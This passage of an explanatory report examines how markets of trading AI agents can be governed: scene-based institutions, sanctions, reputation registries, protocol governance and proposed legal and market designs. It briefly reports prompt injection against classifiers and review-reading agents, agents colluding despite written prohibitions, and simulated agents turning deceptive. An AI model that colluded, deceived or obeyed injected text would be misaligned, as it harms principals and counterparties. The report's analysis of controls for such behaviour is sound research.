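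A server marketplace might have scenes for registration, negotiation, contract and payment. A buyer's agent could make offers in the negotiation scene, but only a registrar could admit new members. Once the buyer's and seller's agents had accepted the same terms, they would move to the contract scene. The buyer would then be obliged to pay, and this obligation would carry over between scenes, so its agent couldn't leave before paying. Each agent communicates through a program called a governor, which passes on only the messages that the scene permits.

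Esteva and colleagues built one tool to draw and check such institutions and another to run them. Designers had to fix the scenes in advance, which is reasonable for an auction held every morning but less practical for three manufacturers that meet online to fill a single order and don't yet know who will do what.

### When messages are sentences

Both designs assume that a message has a fixed type, such as an offer of 12 servers at $1,400. An agent built on a language model may instead write, "We could probably live with $1,400 if Friday works." A controller has to decide whether this is an offer before applying a rule about offers.

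It could use another language model to classify each message, but a classifier that wrongly blocks 1% of legitimate messages will interrupt about a third of 40-message negotiations. The classifier also reads text from the counterparty, so an injected instruction could manipulate it.

The alternative is the two-part negotiation described earlier, in which agents discuss freely but make commitments in a structured format. A controller can then reliably enforce budgets, approvals, deadlines and the order of steps. It can't stop a supplier from lying about a warranty in the free text, or one bidder from telling another its sealed bid, so the institution has to rely on records and penalties to govern much of what agents tell each other.

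Language models also make institutions easier for agents to join. Programmers once had to adapt each agent to an institution's message types. Agents can now read a description of the scenes and take part. But agents that can read a rule don't necessarily obey it. In the Cournot experiment with governance graphs, written prohibitions barely changed the average amount of collusion unless software outside the agents enforced them.

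### An owner, a federation or voluntary bodies

Someone has to write the shared rules and run the controllers that enforce them. This can be a marketplace owner, a federation whose members sign a contract, or several voluntary bodies whose rules overlap.

| | Marketplace owner | Federation | Voluntary bodies |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Membership** | The owner admits and removes companies | Members apply agreed criteria | Each body keeps its own list |
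| **Rule-making** | The owner changes its terms | Members negotiate or vote | Each body publishes rules that others may adopt |
| **Sanctions** | Suspension, withheld payments | Contractual penalties, expulsion | Bad reports, refusal to deal |
| **Exit** | Easy, but customers and ratings stay behind | After a notice period and open obligations | Immediate |

If a supplier sells refurbished servers as new, a marketplace owner can suspend the supplier the same day and refund the buyer from money it hasn't yet paid out. But the owner also earns fees from the supplier's sales, and may sell servers itself. Members who think a suspension is unfair often have nobody else to appeal to.

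A federation can give that decision to a panel that neither side controls. It is slower, and a member with 40% of the trade can block an unwelcome rule by threatening to leave. Among voluntary bodies, a registry might remove the supplier, but a buyer that consults a different registry won't know about the removal.

### Ostrom's principles as a test

The political scientist Elinor Ostrom studied communities that had shared fisheries, pastures and irrigation canals for generations without a private owner or close control by the state. In *Governing the Commons* (1990) she identified eight features that the lasting arrangements tended to have. Applied to a marketplace for agents, they would mean:

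- **Clear boundaries:** everyone can tell which companies are members and what their agents may use.
- **Rules that fit local conditions:** delivery slots and hospital orders can have different rules.
- **Collective choice:** the companies subject to the rules can help change them.
- **Monitoring:** the monitors are members or answer to them.
- **Graduated sanctions:** a first breach brings a small penalty and repeated breaches bring larger ones.
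- **Cheap dispute resolution:** a disagreement over $500 doesn't require a lawsuit.
- **Freedom to organise:** governments let members make their own rules.
- **Nested layers:** local rules operate within wider ones.

Michael Cox and colleagues reviewed 91 studies in 2010 and found Elinor Ostrom's eight design principles well supported for natural resources. By those principles, a marketplace owner does well on boundaries, monitoring and low-cost dispute resolution, but badly on collective choice, which means letting those bound by the rules help change them. A federation can satisfy all eight on paper. Voluntary bodies are often free to organise and have several layers of governance, but their boundaries are weak and few can impose graduated penalties.

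The analogy is weaker than this comparison suggests, because Ostrom's communities had advantages that agent markets lack. In Alanya, a Turkish fishery she described, fishers drew lots for fishing spots and moved to a new one each day. Anyone who took the wrong spot met the person entitled to it, so monitoring took almost no effort. A buyer in an agent market will likewise notice if its delivery slot disappears, but it may not notice if the servers it receives are refurbished rather than new.

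An excluded agent can return under a new identity if its operator only needs a new key, whereas a fisher excluded by their village could not return unrecognized.

### Making a sanction cost something

Punishing an agent achieves little, because it owns nothing and deleting one running copy doesn't harm the company, which can start another. A fine may change the agent's next decision if someone puts a notice of it in the agent's input, but only the principal or operator can be made to pay. A Canadian tribunal followed this logic in *Moffatt v Air Canada* (2024) when it rejected the airline's argument that its chatbot was responsible for its own statements (cited in Blycha, Myint and colleagues, *Law at the Speed of AI*, 2026).

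Whether a sanction deters a principal depends on what the principal loses. Let *g* be the gain from a fraud, *p* the chance that the marketplace detects it, *D* a deposit the supplier then forfeits and *V* the future profit it loses through exclusion. If the supplier keeps the gain even when caught, fraud doesn't pay as long as

*p*(*D* + *V*) ≥ *g*.

Suppose a supplier can earn $3,000 by passing off refurbished servers as new, and the marketplace detects half of such frauds. To deter this, the deposit and the profit the supplier would lose by being excluded must total at least $6,000. A supplier that expects another $20,000 in profit from the marketplace needs no deposit. A supplier that can return under a new name for $100 loses only that amount by being excluded, so its deposit would have to be $5,900.

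Honest newcomers would have to pay the same deposit. *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* (Eric Friedman and Paul Resnick, 2001) showed that this burden is hard to avoid. If anyone can start again under a new name, a community has to treat newcomers with some suspicion, or cheats will keep posing as newcomers. Linking agents to verified companies reduces the problem, as it does with Sybil attacks.

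Exclusion also needs limits. Cutting off a supplier with 40 open orders may hurt 40 buyers, so the marketplace should block new deals but let existing ones finish under supervision. The supplier needs a chance to show that its agent followed an injected instruction or that another company used its name. Marketplaces could share lists of excluded companies to stop those companies moving from one marketplace to the next, but a false entry would shut an honest supplier out of every marketplace that uses the list. Rivals could also use a shared list to keep out a competitor, which may break competition law.

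### Reputation registries

In an open environment, buyers may have to rely on a supplier's reputation. ERC-8004, a draft Ethereum standard, provides three public registries for this. The identity registry holds an agent's address and description. In the reputation registry, clients give an agent a score with descriptive tags and can later revoke it. The validation registry records checks by outsiders. According to Kang and Diponegoro, these checks include secure hardware, cryptographic proofs and validators that repeat the agent's work and lose money if they report falsely.

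Project NANDA, which began at MIT, focuses on how to find agents. In its design, a small index points to a longer, signed description of each agent, which can include credentials from third parties. The description can therefore change without an update to the index. As with a signed Agent Card, the signature doesn't guarantee that the description is true.

False reviews are easy to produce when identities are easy to create. If ten real customers give a supplier an average of 40 out of 100 and the supplier creates 90 fake customers that each give it 100, the average rises to 94. ERC-8004's draft bars owners from reviewing their own agents, but an owner can use another blockchain address. A buyer can ignore reviewers it doesn't trust, and the average returns to 40 if that excludes all the fake customers. A new buyer will probably let a marketplace or a rating company decide which reviewers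 to trust.

Reviews from paying customers are harder to fake. In a 2014 study of hotel reviews, Dina Mayzlin and colleagues compared Tripadvisor, where anyone could post, with Expedia, where a reviewer had to have booked a stay. The pattern of reviews suggested more manipulation on Tripadvisor. A registry could likewise require proof of payment. But a supplier that buys from itself gets its money back, so a fake review costs it only the transaction fee.

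Reviews can also be honest but uninformative, especially when agents write them. People in Project Deal rated their deals as equally fair whether a strong or a weak model had represented them, so their ratings wouldn't have shown which model was weaker. An agent may know even less than its principal, because it often finishes its task before the goods arrive. If it reviews only the negotiation, it can give a high score to a polite supplier that delivers late. A review can also contain an injected instruction that reaches every agent that reads it.

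Reputation affects prices in human markets. Resnick and colleagues had an established eBay seller offer matching postcards under his own name and under new ones, and buyers would pay about 8% more to the established name. The evidence for agents is weaker. Erlei and Meub's simulated buyers often returned to sellers that had cheated them, so a registry may help less if agents read its scores but don't act on them.

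Registration numbers are also a poor guide to actual use. *From Logic Monopoly to Social Contract* (Ruan, 2026) cites a count of more than 770,000 registered agents on Moltbook, of which about 90,700 (roughly 12%) were active in the first three weeks of analysis. Even the active agents may not have traded with anyone, since Moltbook is a social platform.

### Who decides what goes into A2A and MCP

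The main protocols now belong to one organisation. The Linux Foundation (2025) formed the Agentic AI Foundation in December 2025 to take over MCP and two other projects, the agent program goose and a format for instructions to coding agents. A2A followed in August 2026 (Agentic AI Foundation, *A2A joins AAIF's open agentic stack*, 2026). Axios' *Google-backed agentic A2A protocol gets a new home* (2026) reported that the foundation had grown from fewer than 40 members to more than 250, and by 22 October the Agentic AI Foundation (2026) counted 305.

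Members have very different amounts of influence. The fees on the Agentic AI Foundation's *Members* page, with the lower price for companies already in the Linux Foundation, are:

| Tier | Annual fee | Formal influence |
|---|---|---|
| Platinum | $350,000 | A guaranteed board seat for each of eight members |
| Gold | $200,000 | A vote for a shared board seat |
| Silver | $5,000 to $75,000, by size | Working groups and nominations to committees |
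| Associate | Free | No vote or board seat |

The Platinum tier is full. Search Engine Journal lists its members as Amazon Web Services (AWS), Anthropic, Block, Bloomberg, Cloudflare, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. Each also appoints one member of the technical committee that reviews new projects, according to *AAIF's First Quarter Success Story* (Nalley, 2026). David Nalley, who chairs the board, works for AWS. Companies in lower tiers can join working groups on subjects such as identity and agentic commerce, but the board and the committee decide on these groups' proposals.

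Each protocol also has its own technical leadership. An unofficial March 2026 copy of the A2A project's *Agent2Agent (A2A) Governance* gives AWS, Cisco, Google, IBM Research, Microsoft, Salesforce, SAP and ServiceNow one vote each on the project's committee. A meeting needs at least four of the eight members, and a majority of those present decides, so three companies can decide a vote if only four attend. The A2A project's *extension and binding governance* applies the same threshold to official extensions. The committee was due to choose a new composition to take effect 18 months after the project began, in December 2026, or on another date it chose.

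AWS, Google and Microsoft had seats on both bodies, and all three sell cloud services that host A2A agents. Their three votes would be enough to pass a decision in a meeting of four members. They may not vote together, and the project intends its meetings to be open to the public. But a small supplier that only uses A2A has no similar way to object to a change.

The foundation also has authority only over the protocols. It can change what an Agent Card contains, but its role in A2A doesn't give it the power to settle disputes between the buyer and the supplier. If a company misuses a valid A2A message, it is up to its marketplace, its contract partners or the state to deal with it.

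### What governments have contributed

Reid and colleagues' report for the Australian government identifies who can act on each risk in dealings between agents, and describes the gaps that companies and voluntary groups can't close. It makes no policy recommendations, and its publication doesn't commit the government to any. Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority published a voluntary framework for agentic AI in January 2026.

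NIST joined the Agentic AI Foundation in October 2026 as an Associate, so it can take part in technical work but can't vote. Its own work on agent identity is still at the consultation stage. The UNCITRAL model law covers contracts between automated systems, but it applies only in countries that enact it.

Governments can also act after harm occurs. Blycha and colleagues report that California sued the OpenAI Foundation on 16 November 2026 after several alleged cyberattacks involving OpenAI's agents. The state claims that the company endangered the public by developing and testing capable models without adequate safeguards. A lawsuit like this can target a large developer, but it takes too long to help a buyer with a disputed order.

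### Open standards and large platforms

Advocates of a neutral foundation argue that companies won't build on a protocol that a competitor can change at will. The Agentic AI Foundation points out that A2A's supporters include direct competitors, and the A2A project's *A New Chapter for A2A* (2026) presents neutral governance as protection against dependence on one vendor. In *OpenAI, Anthropic and Block join new Linux Foundation effort*, Linux Foundation head Jim Zemlin answered the concern about membership fees by arguing that technical committees set each project's direction and no single member controls it.

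*How to Prevent Open Standards from Getting Captured Again* (2025), an essay from the Social Science Research Council, argues that a company can dominate an open protocol without controlling its text. The essay's example is Android. Anyone can use the basic software, but phone makers that wanted Google's popular apps had to install the whole set and make some Google services the default. The European Commission fined Google €4.34 billion in 2018 over such practices.

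The essay describes a similar risk for MCP. OpenAI and Google now offer to run a developer's whole agent on their own servers. Each company's search tool may be on the same servers as the agent, while a request to an outside tool has to cross the internet. Developers might choose the built-in tool because it is faster, even though MCP treats both alike. The essay proposes letting developers run their own tools beside the agent in the provider's cloud, which would remove most of the delay.

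The large companies have cooperated with some success. OpenAI's system for showing apps inside ChatGPT added features that other MCP programs didn't support, but OpenAI, Anthropic and an independent project then developed a common extension. ChatGPT, Claude and Microsoft's code editor all adopted it in early 2026. Nalley credits the foundation, but the essay described the joint proposal only two weeks after the foundation's launch, so the companies had probably started earlier. The example shows that rivals will share a feature when they all benefit from compatibility. It is weaker evidence of how they would treat rules that cost them money, such as a duty to list outside suppliers fairly.

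Kang and Diponegoro describe a registry that AWS runs for companies' agents, with search, access control and logs. When an agent searches for suppliers, whoever runs the search can influence which sales agent it finds, whatever A2A prescribes for the conversation that follows. A dissatisfied company may copy and change A2A under its open licence, but the new version is useless until the company's trading partners adopt it too. A buyer is therefore better protected if it can also move its agents, records and ratings to another provider.

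### Separation of powers for agents

Ruan argues that today's agents have too much power because the same agent can plan a task, carry it out and judge the result. He proposes a system modelled on constitutional government, in which one part sets the task and its limits, another carries it out, and a third checks the result before the system releases it or takes an irreversible step. Disputes go to a "Judicial DAO", an organisation that makes decisions through rules on a blockchain. A company whose agent breaks the rules can lose a deposit or its ability to receive payments.

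In the server purchase, the buyer's staff would set the limit, the procurement agent would negotiate, and a separate checker would compare the $16,800 order with the limit before the agent accepted. The checker needs the current limit. Ruan enforces the task's limits through immutable smart contracts. Such a contract could have locked in the mistaken $20,000 limit unless it allowed the buyer to replace that limit.

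Separation also helps only if the parts fail in different ways. If the same language model negotiates the order and checks it, it may make the same mistake about "deadline" in both steps, and one injected instruction may work in both. Ordinary software that compares two numbers is a more independent check than a second copy of the model.

Ruan supports the proposal with evidence that existing agents fail, including a benchmark in which combined attacks succeeded 84.3% of the time on average. He also cites a simulated economy in which 31.4% of agents became deceptive during crises. These results support outside controls in general, but they don't show that three branches work better than a simple spending check. His main example, a settlement of securities across several currencies, is a design rather than a trial. Ruan works for the NetX Foundation, whose own token would serve as the deposit,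 and the paper has not been peer-reviewed. He acknowledges that the paper doesn't settle why participants should accept the organisation's decisions as legitimate.

### A legal person behind every agent

Existing protocols can show that an agent had technical permission, but not who is legally responsible for it or whether that person validly granted the authority. To address this, Blycha and colleagues propose the Autonomy Under Law Architecture (AULA), which would register each agent as a legal object linked to an identified person or company. A "smart legal instrument" attached to the agent would record its authority in a form that software can evaluate, together with the law in force at the time, whenever the agent acts.

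If the buyer had updated the instrument on Wednesday, it could have blocked the order on Thursday. The supplier could also use the registry to find out whom to sue, and revoking an agent's registration would end its authority. Because each registration can be traced to a legal person, a banned company would find it harder to return under a new name than it would on a registry that lists only keys.

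Software can check a $10,000 limit, but it may not be able to evaluate whether a delivery was "reasonable", since courts may disagree about that and the buyer's and supplier's countries may have different laws. If a language model interprets such clauses, the system again depends on a model's judgement. AULA would also give the registry a lot of power, because Blycha and colleagues want organisations to admit only registered agents. A slow or biased registry could then keep a small supplier out of the market.

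Blycha and colleagues have published open protocols for parts of the design. They list registry governance, a formal threat model, a basis in legislation and empirical validation as open questions. They also acknowledge that participants outside the framework are a limitation. They predict broad economic instability if states don't adopt such constraints quickly enough. AULA hasn't been trialled, so there is little evidence for that prediction or for the claim that AULA would prevent the instability.

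### Markets with a controlled border

Nenad Tomašev and colleagues at Google DeepMind want to shape the market in which agents meet. In *Virtual Agent Economies* (2025), they classify "sandbox economies" by whether someone designed them and how easily money and effects pass into the human economy. They warn that the present trend leads to an unplanned market with few barriers to the rest of the economy. In *Distributional AGI Safety* (2025), they propose closed or partly closed markets with audits, reputation systems and human oversight.

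One proposal is to give each user's agent the same amount of virtual currency and let the agents bid for scarce resources. If 100 buyers each receive 1,000 credits for delivery slots, a large company can't outbid a small one just by being richer. Each buyer can save its credits for the slots it needs most. The scheme requires one budget per user.

Connecting the credit market to the outside economy is harder. If companies can buy credits with dollars, the richest can again outbid the others. If they can't, the market works for delivery slots but not for buying servers, because the supplier wants real money. A partly closed market could let agents trade freely inside it but hold every outside payment for an hour. The delay would work much like a clearance period, giving people time to stop a sudden wave of orders, but it would also hold up every urgent outside purchase.

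Ruan draws on the same researchers' concern that careful agents may lose business because safety checks make them slower and more expensive. A controlled market can address this by requiring the same checks of every participant. But if a competing market has no checks and lower prices, companies have a reason to trade there unless the controlled market offers something they can't get elsewhere, such as insurance or access to large buyers.

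The designs have reached different stages:

| Design | What exists | What remains untested |
|---|---|---|
| Law-governed interaction | Working software, Moses | Control of free-language negotiation between companies |
| Electronic institutions | Tools to design and run them | Scenes for agents that write free text |
| Governance graph | A simulation with two firms | A market with real companies and unknown costs |
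| Separation of powers (Ruan) | An architecture and a design-level case study | Whether three branches outperform simpler checks |
| AULA (Blycha and colleagues) | An architecture and published protocols | The whole system in use, and its basis in law |
| Controlled agent markets | A conceptual proposal | Whether the border holds when outside trade is cheaper |
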